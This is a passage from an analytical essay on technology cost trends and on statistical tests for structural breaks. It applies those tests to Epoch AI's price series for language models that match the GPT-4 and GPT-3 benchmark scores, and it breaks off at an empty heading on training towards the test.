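Fuel cells were generously subsidised in both Japan and California, but Wei, Smith and Sohn (2016), in *Analysis of Fuel Cell Markets in Japan and the US*, found a learning rate of 12% for home units in Japan and between zero and 5% for commercial systems in California. They point to weak competition in California, where Bloom Energy was almost the only supplier of medium-sized systems. But the Japanese units were also far smaller, sold in much larger numbers and had a national sales target.

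They estimate that competition had only a small direct effect even in Japan. The price of a home unit there fell 42% between 2009 and 2013, from about $34,700 to $20,000. They attribute a 23% reduction to larger production volumes, 19% to better design, and the remaining 7% to margins, competition and everything else. (These reductions compound, so they sum to more than 42%.) Still, the Californian case is a useful check on the lighting studies, because a deployment programme there had little visible effect on prices.

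### Shortages of an input

Solar module prices stopped falling again for about four years in the mid-2000s, even though cumulative production kept growing quickly. Module makers needed the same purified silicon as chipmakers, and new silicon plants took years to build. As solar production grew, the spot price of silicon rose from around $30 per kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Then new silicon plants opened, the financial crisis weakened demand, and module prices more than halved by 2011.

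A trend fitted to solar module prices from 2004 to 2008 would have suggested that modules had stopped getting cheaper, while one fitted to the next three years would have shown a decline far faster than the long-run rate. Neither period was typical, because the shortage kept prices high and they fell quickly once it ended. In such an episode, a line fitted to several decades of data gives better forecasts than the random walk described earlier, which treats the price rise as permanent.

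The effect of an input's price on total cost depends on the input's share of that cost. If silicon makes up a fifth of the cost of a solar module and its price triples, the module costs 40% more. Financing costs can also change the total cost of technologies that require a large initial investment. Baumgärtner and Farmer, whose solar forecasts are discussed in the previous section, found that the yearly cost of repaying investors, per dollar invested, fell about 1% a year in most countries from the 1990s to 2020. It rose when interest rates went up from 2022, so they do not extend the earlier decline into the future.

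### Components that do not get cheaper

A product's cost decline slows not only when part of the cost is fixed, as described earlier, but whenever its parts get cheaper at different rates. Suppose that component i makes up a share sᵢ of the total cost and that its cost falls at a constant log rate kᵢ. The total then falls at the rate

r = Σ sᵢkᵢ,

the average of the components' rates weighted by their shares. The shares shift towards the slower components, so r changes over time according to

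dr/dt = −Σ sᵢ(kᵢ − r)².

The sum on the right is the weighted variance of the components' rates. A variance is never negative, so the decline in total cost never speeds up, and it slows fastest when the rates differ most.

Baumgärtner and Farmer collected cost data for onshore wind in 68 countries and solar power in 65. They split the investment cost into equipment (the turbine or solar module) and everything else, mainly installation, permits and other hardware. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of a wind farm have varied widely between countries but have not fallen on average for almost three decades.

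In 2023 the two parts of a wind farm's investment cost, the turbine and everything else, were of similar size. If each is half of the total and only the turbine gets cheaper, at 4% a year, the total falls 2% in the first year. After 25 years, the turbine is about a quarter of the total, which falls 1.1% a year, and after 50 years the total falls 0.5% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that wind electricity will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, more than five times their forecast for solar, and that its cost will eventually approach a floor of about $35.

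Their explanation is that much of the saving on turbines came from making them bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and installers have standardised their work. Since 1990, module costs and the other costs of a solar installation have each fallen about 12% a year, so neither has come to dominate the total.

The wind floor depends on installation costs staying flat. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their model by withholding the most recent data and forecasting them. The forecasts showed no statistically significant difference from the actual values, which supports the model over a few years, but not as far as 2050. Solar costs could also reach a floor. In 2023, modules cost about $260 per kilowatt, and the other investment costs were between $300 and $900 per kilowatt. If those other costs were $600 and stopped falling, even free modules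 would reduce the total investment by only 30%.

Other products show the same shift in cost shares. In the fuel cell study, the stack, which generates the electricity, made up only about 10% of the modelled cost of a home system at 15,000 units a year, so further improvements to it could hardly affect the price. As DNA sequencing got cheaper, collecting samples and analysing data took up more of the cost of a genome project, and the falling price of sequencing overstated the savings to researchers. Ouassou and colleagues describe a study that models the cost of electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, by adding up components with separate experience curves. In that study, the learning rate of the whole machine declines as capacity grows. Forecasters can use this approach to anticipate a slowdown before it appears in the total cost, but they need a breakdown of costs that companies rarely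 publish.

### Rates over decades

Despite these disturbances, some technologies have stayed close to one rate for decades. *The experience curve theory and its application* (Samadi, 2018) plots solar module prices from 1975 to 2015 against cumulative capacity. A single line with a learning rate of 22% accounts for 93% of the variation in the logarithm of price, although the period includes the change around 1980 and the silicon shortage. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that the cost of solar electricity fell about 1,000-fold between 1957 and 2005 and has fallen tenfold since 2006. These figures imply similar declines of roughly 13% and 11% a year, even though solar went from powering satellites to supplying national grids.

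Not every technology shows this regularity. Samadi found strong relationships between experience and cost mainly for small, modular technologies, and weak ones for large, complex power plants. For American wind projects between 1983 and 2015, an experience curve with a 6% learning rate explains only a third of the variation in cost. The National Academies' *Modeling the Economics of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation* (2011) mentions early power-plant environmental equipment whose costs departed substantially from a straight experience curve.

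Some apparent changes in learning rates come from having too few data points. One study of compact fluorescents estimated a learning rate of 21.4% from prices in four years (1992, 1993, 1994 and 1998). When Smith and colleagues removed the 1998 price, the rate rose to 36.6%, and the three remaining points lay almost perfectly on the line. An analyst in 1994 would have seen a precise trend, and the 1998 price would then have looked like a break in it.

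Differences between sources can have a similar effect. Nemet calculated solar learning rates of 26% from one price survey and 17% from another, and the surveys disagreed most about the 1970s, just before the apparent bend. If production grew 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 per watt in 2039 at the first rate and in 2067 at the second. Modules had already fallen below that price by 2023, to about $0.26 per watt. Production had grown much faster than 15% a year, so the forecast could be decades off even if the learning rate was right.

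A trend line that fits forty years of prices well can also have large errors over three years. Solar prices sometimes halved or stalled over several years, even though a single line fits the whole record well. The silicon shortage lasted about four years, the fastest decline in DNA sequencing costs lasted about as long, and the steep fall in North American bulb prices lasted seven. The 13x estimate for AI covers only five years, about the length of one of these episodes, so a forecaster cannot tell from the prices alone whether it is a long-run rate or a temporary one.

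## Statistical tests for a change in a trend

An apparent bend in a cost trend may be noise. A test for a structural break measures how much better a trend line fits the data when it is allowed to change, then compares that improvement with what chance alone would produce. The simplest test requires the date of the possible break to be specified in advance. Others estimate the date or the number of breaks, or update their result as each new cost figure arrives.

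### A break at a known date

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test for a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Each fit leaves a sum of squared residuals (SSR), the total of the squared distances between the points and the line. Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, gives the test statistic as

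F = [(SSR_all − SSR_before − SSR_after) / k] / [(SSR_before + SSR_after) / (n − 2k)],

where n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each line, here two (level and slope). A large F means that splitting the line removed much more error than two extra coefficients would normally remove.

The invented series below gives the natural logarithm of a cost over ten quarters. Suppose a price war ended after quarter 4, and the analyst knew this before seeing the costs.

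| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log cost | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A single line leaves a sum of squared residuals of 0.652. Separate lines for quarters 0–4 and 5–9 leave 0.10 each, and their slopes imply that the decline slowed from 11x to 3.3x per year. The F statistic is (0.452/2)/(0.200/6), or 6.8. If the trend had not changed and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 5.14 only 5% of the time and 6.8 only 2.9% of the time, so the analyst can reject a constant trend at the 5% level.

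The test works much less well when it assumes the wrong break date. Zivot simulated 200 observations with a jump halfway through. F was 377 for a break at the true date, 13 for one a quarter of the way through and 11 for one three quarters of the way through. In another simulated series, the slope drifted a little at every step, and the test at three quarters did not detect the change. The formula also assumes that the data are equally noisy on both sides of the break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends a variant called the Wald test, which can allow for unequal noise.

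A more common mistake is to choose the date by looking at the chart. Christiano (1992), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, examined the claim that the trend in US gross national product had broken since the Second World War. Conventional probabilities made the break look more certain than it was, because they were calculated as if researchers had picked the date before examining the data. After correcting for this, Christiano found too little evidence to reject an unbroken trend.

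### A break at an unknown date

In 1960 Richard Quandt suggested calculating the statistic at every plausible date and keeping the largest value. For the ten-quarter series, with at least three points on each side, the results are:

| Last quarter before the break | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The largest F, 8.2, puts the break one quarter too early. At a single date chosen in advance, an F this large would occur by chance 1.9% of the time. But the search tests five dates, so the probability that at least one F reaches 8.2 by chance could be as high as 9.7%, though it is probably lower because the tests use overlapping data. An analyst who chose the date in advance could reject a constant trend at the 5% level, but one who searched for it might not be able to.

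A search therefore needs a higher critical value, the threshold that the statistic must exceed. Donald Andrews derived these values in 1993 and published more accurate ones in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003). The table below gives the 5% values for large samples, converted to the scale of the F statistic. The search covers the middle 70% of the sample because a line fitted to a few points at either end is unreliable.

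| Coefficients that may change | One date, mid-sample | Search over the middle 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

These critical values can be far too low for small samples. When the search is limited to the middle 40% of the sample, as in the ten-quarter example, the 1% critical value for two coefficients is about 7.1. The example's F of 8.2 exceeds that, although the true probability of an F this large without a change in trend is at least 1.9%. Andrews's theory also assumes that the explanatory variables have a stable distribution, which calendar time does not.

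Simulating the test statistic's distribution is safer than relying on large-sample theory. Hansen tested a model of quarterly American economic growth from 1960 to 2011 and obtained a p-value of 0.8% from the large-sample theory. He then generated artificial data with no break and noise matched to the model's errors, and recorded the largest statistic from each sample. The simulated p-value was 10.6%, so the apparent break was no longer significant. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's critical values also perform poorly when the noise varies over time or the explanatory variables change slowly, and proposed a similar simulation as a remedy.

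The search also estimates the date of the break by choosing the date at which the two lines leave the least error. This estimate can be very imprecise. In Hansen's growth model, the estimated break was in the last quarter of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed to stay reliable when breaks are small, gave 1981 to 2011, the end of the data. In the ten-quarter series, F is nearly as large at the neighbouring dates, so the data are weak evidence for any one quarter.

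### Several breaks

Testing for one break can fail when there are two. Suppose a shortage slows the fall in a cost for two years and the old rate then returns, as happened with solar modules in the 2000s. Any single split leaves both slow and normal years on at least one side, so the years on that side don't follow a single trend.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that fits several breaks together. Given a series, a minimum segment length and a number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total SSR. Checking every combination of dates would take too long, because a five-year monthly series has about 5 million ways to place five breaks. The same series has at most 1,830 possible segments, so Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, calculate the SSR of each segment once. They then find the best one-break division of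 the data up to each month, use those results to find the best two-break divisions, and so on.

To choose the number of breaks, the analyst can test no break against one, then one against two, stopping when another break doesn't significantly improve the fit. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that this procedure sometimes stops too early. In the shortage example, the analyst might find that no single break improves the fit enough and never test for two. They recommend first testing no breaks against any number up to a limit, usually five, and using the sequential test only to refine the count. They also report that estimating breaks one at a time gives correct dates in large samples without a trend but can fail when the breaks are in a linear trend.

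The standard method lets the level jump whenever the slope changes. Estima, which makes econometrics software, notes in its documentation that the method cannot fit lines that must meet at the break. Segmented regression can fit such lines, using the equation that Smith and colleagues fitted to light bulb prices. The analyst supplies a series and the number of bends, and the regression estimates the date of each bend and the slope on either side.

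Joined lines need one fewer coefficient per break than separate lines, which makes a real change in slope easier to detect. In the ten-quarter series, if the analyst specifies in advance that the lines meet halfway between quarters 4 and 5, F rises to 15.6 and the probability falls from 2.9% to about 0.6%. But when the lines must meet, a one-off jump can look like a change in slope, as with the bulb prices. An analyst should therefore fit both joined and separate lines unless outside evidence shows that the level did not jump.

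### Penalties for extra breaks

Another approach is to add a fixed penalty, β, for each break and minimise

total cost of the segments + β × number of breaks,

where the "cost" of a segment measures how badly its line fits. The analyst supplies the series, a measure of fit and β, and gets back both the number of breaks and their dates.

With fit measured by the SSR, the total for the ten-quarter series is 0.652 with no breaks, 0.175 with the best single break and 0.143 with the best two. The first break lowers the total by 0.477 and the second by a further 0.032. An analyst can therefore get no breaks, one or two by choosing β. A β above 0.477 gives no breaks, a β between 0.032 and 0.477 gives one, and a β below 0.032 gives two.

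The Schwarz criterion is a common way to set the penalty. It selects the model with the lowest value of n ln(SSR) + p ln(n), where p is the number of estimated parameters. Each break adds three parameters (a level, a slope and a date), which raises the penalty by 6.9 in the example. The first break lowers n ln(SSR) by 13.1 and the second by only 2.0, so the criterion selects one break.

Rebecca Killick and colleagues introduced a fast algorithm for such problems, called PELT, in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It works through the data once and finds the best total B(t) for the observations up to each time t:

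B(t) = min over s of [B(s) + C(s, t) + β],

where s is a possible date for the last break and C(s, t) is the cost of the segment after s. If B(s) + C(s, t) is already at least as large as B(t), a last break at s can never become the best choice later, so the algorithm discards it. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) lists applications to DNA sequences and oceanographic data, where series can be very long.

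AI price records are so short that PELT's speed hardly matters, but the choice of the penalty β does. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) describes how to run PELT over a range of penalties. A break found across a wide range deserves more confidence than one found only at a particular β, provided the assumptions about the noise are right.

### Monitoring new data

Forecasters also need to notice a break soon after it happens. One method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. Each quarter, the analyst fits the trend to past data, forecasts the next value, and adds the forecast error, divided by its standard deviation, to a running total. If the trend is constant, positive and negative errors roughly cancel. The test signals a change when the total crosses a limit that widens over time.

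If the analyst kept the old line after costs jumped by d, every forecast would miss by d, and the total error after three quarters would be 3d. If the slope changed by d per quarter instead, the forecasts would miss by d, 2d and 3d, for a total of 6d. In practice, the analyst refits the line each quarter, which absorbs part of the change and shrinks later errors. Zivot describes the test as essentially one for changes in the level, with little ability to detect other changes. Casini and Perron warn that tests of this type can become less likely to detect a break as the break gets larger, because it inflates the estimate of ordinary noise.

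Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) instead calculates the probability of each possible "run length", the number of periods since the last change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) explains the basic idea simply: at each step, the run length either grows by one or returns to zero. The analyst supplies the chance of a change in any period and a model for the data within a run. The method updates the probabilities with

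P(r_t, x_1…x_t) = Σ P(r_t | r_(t−1)) × P(x_t | r_(t−1), data in the run) × P(r_(t−1), x_1…x_(t−1)),

where r_t is the run length, x_t is the newest value, and the sum runs over all possible values of r_(t−1). The first factor is the prior chance that the run continues or ends. The second is how well the run predicted the new value, and the third carries forward the previous result. Dividing by the total over all run lengths gives probabilities that sum to one.

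Suppose log cost has been falling by 0.6 per quarter (45%), with a standard deviation of 0.2 around that rate, and the fall then slows to 0.2 per quarter (18%). The table assumes that the analyst knows the old rate and that the new rate could differ from it with a standard deviation of about 0.77.

| Slow quarters observed | Probability of a change, 5% prior chance per quarter | Probability of a change, 1% prior chance per quarter |
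|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 35% | 9% |
| 3 | 77% | 39% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% |

After three quarters, an analyst who expects a change every five years on average would think one had probably happened, while an analyst who expects one every 25 years would not. A few years of data aren't enough to determine which prior is better. The method can also misclassify an isolated extreme value as a new regime. The deforestation study addresses this by modelling outliers separately.

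### False breaks in a constant trend

Most of these tests assume that errors around the line are independent. Costs that follow the random walk with drift, described earlier, violate this assumption because every shock shifts all later costs. Such costs can stay far above or below a line for years and then return to it, even though the underlying rate never changes.

The following series has a constant rate by construction. Each quarter, the cost falls by either 57% or 36%, with equal probability, so the average fall on the log scale is 0.64 per quarter, or 13x per year. To make the example reproducible, the first 30 decimals of pi determine the draws, with an odd digit giving a 57% fall and an even digit a 36% fall. The cost falls by 57% in 11 of the first 15 quarters, but in only 6 of the next 15.

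The best-fitting joined lines for this series bend around quarter 15, where the decline appears to slow from 18x to 10x per year. Quandt's search, which also allows a jump in the level, gives a maximum F statistic of 45, far above Andrews's critical value of 5.9. An analyst would therefore report overwhelming evidence of a break, although the series has none.

The remedy is to test the quarterly changes in log cost instead of the log costs themselves. In a random walk with drift, these changes are independent draws around a constant average, and a change in the rate of decline shifts that average. For the pi series, the largest F for such a shift is 3.6, below both the 8.7 required when the date is found by searching and the 4.2 required for a date chosen in advance.

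*Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) showed that an analyst can estimate a break near the middle of a random walk when none exists, and *A Note on Spurious Break and Regime Shift in Cointegrating Relationship* (Bai, 1996) proved this rigorously. *Spurious number of breaks* (Nunes, Newbold and Kuan, 1996) showed that the Schwarz criterion finds too many breaks in these series. A longer record does not help, because a random walk moves further from any fixed line over time.

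Testing the changes can miss a break when shocks are temporary. An unusually high cost in one quarter affects two changes, one up and one down, which adds noise. In the ten-quarter series, where the points scatter around two lines, the test of quarterly changes at the known date gives an F of 4.1, below the required 5.6, so it misses a break that the ordinary Chow test detected.

A short record is rarely enough to tell whether shocks are permanent. *Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* (Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor, 2009) therefore combines a test of the levels with a test of the changes, weighting each according to the data. It provides versions for trend lines that meet at the break and for lines that jump there. Casini and Perron prefer a related test by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, which detects more of the real breaks overall.

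For technology costs, it is better to start by testing the period-to-period changes, because the random walk performed well in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. But they also found that shocks carry over from one period to the next, which makes consecutive changes correlated. Even this test will therefore produce too many false breaks unless it allows for the correlation.

### How much data a test needs

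A test's power is the probability that it detects a real break of a given size. Suppose a cost falls 13x per year for 20 quarters and then 4.7x per year, following a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.25 per quarter (equivalent to the 0.5 per year in the earlier forecasting example). The table gives the approximate power of a test of the quarterly changes at the 5% significance level.

| Quarters since the slowdown | Date known | Date found by searching |
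|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 14% |
| 8 | 68% | 30% |
| 12 | 80% | 44% |
| 20 | 90% | 61% |

These figures are calculated as if the standard deviation were known. Those in the search column are slightly too low because they include only detections at the true date. An analyst who did not know the date would probably still have missed the slowdown after three years, when a forecast at the old rate would be too low by a factor of 21. A result of "no significant break" is therefore weak evidence that the rate is constant.

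Collecting prices monthly instead of quarterly would hardly improve these figures. The average monthly change over two years depends only on the first and last prices, as the average quarterly change does. More frequent data give a better estimate of the noise, but a better estimate of the rate needs a longer period. (If shocks were temporary and independent, frequent measurements would help, because the errors would average out.)

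Power is lowest near the end of the sample, the part that matters most for forecasting. Searches usually exclude the last 15% of the data, which is nine months of a five-year record. Andrews devised a separate test for this period. It measures how poorly the trend fits the latest few observations and compares that with the fit over every earlier stretch of the same length. With 20 earlier quarters and four recent ones, there are only 17 such stretches, so the test gives a rough probability.

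Results can also change as data accumulate. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found mixed evidence that labour productivity growth had slowed since 1990. The conclusions varied considerably from year to year, partly because the data were revised and partly because new observations made the supposed breaks look different. A forecaster who repeats a test at the 5% level every quarter and acts on the first significant result will have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, because each repetition can produce one.

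### A simulated acceleration in AI progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how quickly they could detect a change in the pace of AI capability growth. Their method combines scores from many tests into one capability scale. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D. The model's predicted score follows an S-shaped curve in C − D and is 50% when C equals D. On this scale, the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units per year.

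They then simulated test scores for models whose capabilities grow linearly until the start of 2027 and twice as fast afterwards. Their example settings use 600 models released over ten years and 30 tests, with each model taking a random quarter of the tests. The noise in capability has a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about a month of progress at the measured rate. They estimated capabilities from these scores and fitted two connected straight lines, mainly to the best models at each date. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold.

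In the main example, the method detected the doubling about three months after it began. With moderate noise and all models accelerating, detection took two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration mattered little, and the method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly faster than a twofold or eightfold one.

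When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the method detected 90% of real accelerations, and one occurred in a tenth of the periods monitored, only about 21% of the accelerations it reported would be real.

The threshold helps explain the false alarms because it is based on a ratio of slopes and ignores the uncertainty in each slope. A line fitted to a few recent models can easily be twice as steep by chance. Ho and colleagues call their procedure ad hoc, recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and suggest that established time-series methods might work better.

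Three months is also an optimistic estimate for anyone monitoring AI costs. The simulation has about 60 new models a year, whereas the lowest price for a fixed performance level may change only a few times a year. The simulation also assumes that models scatter independently around the trend. If shocks to costs are instead permanent, as in a random walk, detection would take longer and a method that fits lines to the levels would produce more false alarms.

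## A worked test on real AI price data

In 2025 Epoch AI published a table of the cheapest language models that matched GPT-4's original score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. The prices, in dollars per million tokens, stop in December 2024 and are long out of date, but there are only six, which is few enough to test by hand.

| Date | Cheapest model | Price | Fall since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | |
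| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 2.5-fold |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 12-fold |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 3.8-fold |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 1.1-fold |

The series is a running minimum of price. Epoch AI went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model had.

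### One line through six prices

Let t be the time in years since the first price and y the natural logarithm of the price. The slope of the best-fitting line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² = −6.277 / 1.673 = −3.75 per year,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages. That is a decline of 43x per year, which Epoch AI rounds to 40x. If the errors around the line are independent and normally distributed, the 95% interval runs from 2.3x to 800x per year.

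The line doesn't show an apparent sharp slowdown in 2024. From March 2023 to May 2024 the price fell from $37.50 to $0.13, or 133x per year. From May to December 2024 it fell by one cent, or 1.1x per year. Both rates are uncertain. The 133x figure uses only the first and last prices of its period, and a line fitted to all five prices gives 76x. The 1.1x figure could be anywhere from 1.0x to 1.3x because the table rounds prices to whole cents.

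One way to test for a slowdown in May 2024 is to extend the line fitted to the first five prices to December and see whether the sixth price fits. The line predicts 3.8 cents, about a third of the actual 12 cents. But the five prices scatter so widely that the 95% prediction interval runs from 0.002 cents to $70, so almost any price a seller might have charged in December 2024 would have been consistent with the old trend.

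### What a break test can detect

The Chow test from the previous section needs at least two prices on each side of the break, which leaves three possible dates. With six prices and two coefficients per line, its formula reduces to

F = SSR_all / SSR_split − 1,

where SSR_split is the squared error that remains after fitting separate lines. The probability of a value at least this large without a break is 1/(1 + F). To reach the 5% level, F must be at least 19, so the separate lines have to remove 95% of the squared error.

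| Last price before the break | SSR_split | F | Probability without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | 5.72 | 0.3 | 76% |
| 26 February 2024 | 0.69 | 9.8 | 9% |
| 4 March 2024 | 3.93 | 0.9 | 52% |

A single trend line leaves a squared error of 7.49. Splitting the line just before Claude 3 Haiku removes 91% of that error, but this is still not enough to establish that the trend changed. Allowing for a search over all three possible break dates raises the probability of getting a reduction this large by chance to as much as 28%.

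The best split falls in the week of the 12-fold drop, not in May, when the fall in price seemed to slow. The rates on either side are similar, at 6.3x per year before and 4.1x after, which suggests a level shift. Fitting two parallel lines with a jump between them gives a rate of 5.3x per year throughout, a 21-fold jump, and a squared error of 0.73, hardly more than with separate slopes. This takes only one extra coefficient, and F is 27.9 against a required 10.1. If the date had been chosen in advance, the probability of an F this large without a real jump would be 1.3%. But the date was chosen from the data, and because the jump could have gone in five places, the probability could be as high as 6.6%.

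The good fit of the parallel lines also does not show that the rate stayed the same. The 95% interval for the change in the log slope runs from −5.3 to +6.2 per year. The yearly factor of decline could therefore have become 200 times larger or 470 times smaller after the jump, and we could not detect the change from these six prices.

The estimated trend therefore depends on how the release of one model, Claude 3 Haiku, is treated. Treating it as a one-off downward jump gives a steady decline of 5.3x per year, while counting it as part of the trend up to May 2024 gives a decline of 133x per year that nearly stopped after that month. Because the series has no prices between 26 February and 4 March, a jump also fits the data exactly as well as an extremely fast decline that lasted one week.

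The forecast depends on which model is chosen. Starting from 12 cents in December 2024, the single line predicts a price of 0.3 cents in December 2025, the level shift 2.3 cents, and the slowdown 10.5 cents.

### A longer series

Epoch AI's table also lists prices for the cheapest model over time that matched GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This series has nine prices over almost three years.

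| Date | Cheapest model | Price | Its MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2021 | GPT-3 | $60.00 | 43.9% |
| 1 September 2022 | GPT-3 | $20.00 | 43.9% |
| 6 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | 68.0% |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 Chat 13B | $0.56 | 45.0% |
| 1 December 2023 | Llama 2 7B | $0.20 | 45.3% |
| 14 April 2024 | Llama 2 7B | $0.13 | 45.3% |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 71.0% |
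| 24 September 2024 | Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08 | 64.0% |
| 3 October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 75.0% |

A single trend line gives a price decline of 12x per year, with a 95% interval from 7.6x to 18x, which is far narrower than the interval for the GPT-4 series. Prices fell 17x per year up to December 2023 and 3.5x per year from then until October 2024, measured from the first price to the last in each period.

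The Chow test does not confirm a break in December 2023, because F is 3.1 and would have to exceed 5.8. Among the break dates that leave at least three prices on each side, the largest F is 4.0, for a break just after GPT-3.5 Turbo's release in March 2023.

If the lines must meet in December 2023, the evidence for a slowdown looks stronger. The rate slows from 20x to 3.8x per year, and F rises to 7.3. That exceeds the threshold of 6.0 for a date chosen in advance, but not the 8.7 in Andrews's large-sample table for a date found by searching. With only nine prices, the proper threshold is probably higher still. A slowdown is plausible, but calling it significant would mean treating a date picked by eye as if it had been chosen in advance.

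Testing the quarterly changes, to allow for permanent shocks, shows no sign of a break in either series. With the lowest price at the end of each quarter, the largest F values are 1.2 for the GPT-4 series and 1.5 for the GPT-3 series. Even if the break date were known in advance, they would have to reach 6.6 and 5.0 to indicate a break. These thresholds assume that the changes are normally distributed, which is a poor fit here because many are exactly zero and a few are huge.

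### Steps that only go down

A running minimum cannot rise, so it hides upward level shifts. If the cheapest provider withdraws a model and customers have to pay more, the series keeps the old low price.

Slowdowns are also hard to see because the series gains a point only when a model sets a new low price. During a stall it gains none, and a line fitted to the existing points doesn't account for the months since the last one. Epoch AI's data run at least to 5 February 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash at 18 cents. That model reached GPT-4's score but was not cheaper than Phi 4, so it isn't in the series. Adding a point for that day, with the lowest price still at 12 cents, lowers the fitted rate from 43x to 30x per year.

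For the same reason, the estimated rate depends heavily on when the data end. An analyst who refitted the line after each new low in 2024 would have obtained these rates:

| Latest price included | Fitted rate |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2024 | 6.3x per year |
| 4 March 2024 | 25x per year |
| 10 May 2024 | 76x per year |
| 13 December 2024 | 43x per year |

A study that ends just after a large drop will overestimate the long-run rate, and later data will seem to show a slowdown. Ending just before the drop has the opposite effect.

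### The choice of threshold

Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33.0%, the minimum for the GPT-4 series. That minimum is uncertain because Epoch AI had no direct result for the original GPT-4 and assumed it matched the June 2023 version. Scores on this test have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

If Claude 3 Haiku had scored one point lower, it would have dropped out, and the price would have stayed at $6.00 until mid-April 2024, when two other models cut it to $1.20 and then to $0.89 on consecutive days. The fitted rate would hardly change, at 41x per year. But the best date for a break would move from the first week of March to late April or early May, and F would fall from 9.8 to 3.4. The answers to one or two exam questions can therefore create or remove most of the evidence for a break.

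The threshold is also close to the 25% that guessing would score on a test with four options. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) corrects for guessing, so a reported 75% on GPQA Diamond means 81.25% of answers correct, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese press report on the study. On that scale, GPT-4's 33% becomes about 11%.

Prices fell much faster in 2024 at a higher score threshold. At 50%, GPT-4 Turbo's score, the lowest price fell from $7.50 in May to $0.12 in December, more than 60-fold. At 33%, GPT-4's score, it fell 8% over almost the same months. Phi 4 caused most of the late drop at 50% and set the final price at both thresholds. The slowdown at GPT-4's score therefore did not reflect a general halt in price declines. Across all its tests, Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024.

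A low threshold can also make the running minimum track the cheapest model on the market, whatever its quality, instead of how cheaply a developer could supply a model that only just meets the threshold. This had happened to the GPT-3 series by October 2024, when the cheapest model that matched GPT-3's 43.9% scored 75%. The series for thresholds of 64.8% and 68% end with the same model at the same price of 7 cents. If nobody sells a model as weak as GPT-3, the price in the series flattens even while the cost of making such a model keeps falling. This could account for some of the apparent slowdown after December 2023.

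### A growing list of models

The lowest of many prices tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. Suppose the natural log prices of models at some level are normally distributed around a fixed mean, with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of two prices is on average 0.56 below the mean, and the lowest of 30 is 2.04 below it. A researcher whose list grows from two models to 30 would typically record a 4.4-fold fall even if no seller changed a price. Doubling the list to 60 would lower the minimum by another factor of just 1.3. Expanding coverage therefore produces a fast decline followed by a slow one, which researchers can easily mistake for a change in slope.

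Epoch AI's table has two prices dated 2023 and about 30 dated 2024 for models at GPT-4's level. Much of that growth was real, since more companies were selling such models, but some models entered the table late. The table dates both Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 12 August 2024, although Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Google released Gemini 1.0 Pro that December. A model entered after cheaper ones have appeared cannot set a record low price. If Gemini 1.0 Pro cost its listed 75 cents in December 2023, the series should have a 20-fold drop that month, and the drop in March 2024 should be 1.5-fold instead of 12-fold.

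Price records have gaps too. Gundlach and colleagues took their prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They warn that copies six months apart could make progress look irregular, because a gradual price decline between two copies appears as a single drop.

A change of data source can itself cause a level shift. The first six prices in the GPT-3 series come from Epoch AI's records and the last three from Artificial Analysis, so the source changes during the period when prices seem to fall more slowly.

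### Training towards the test

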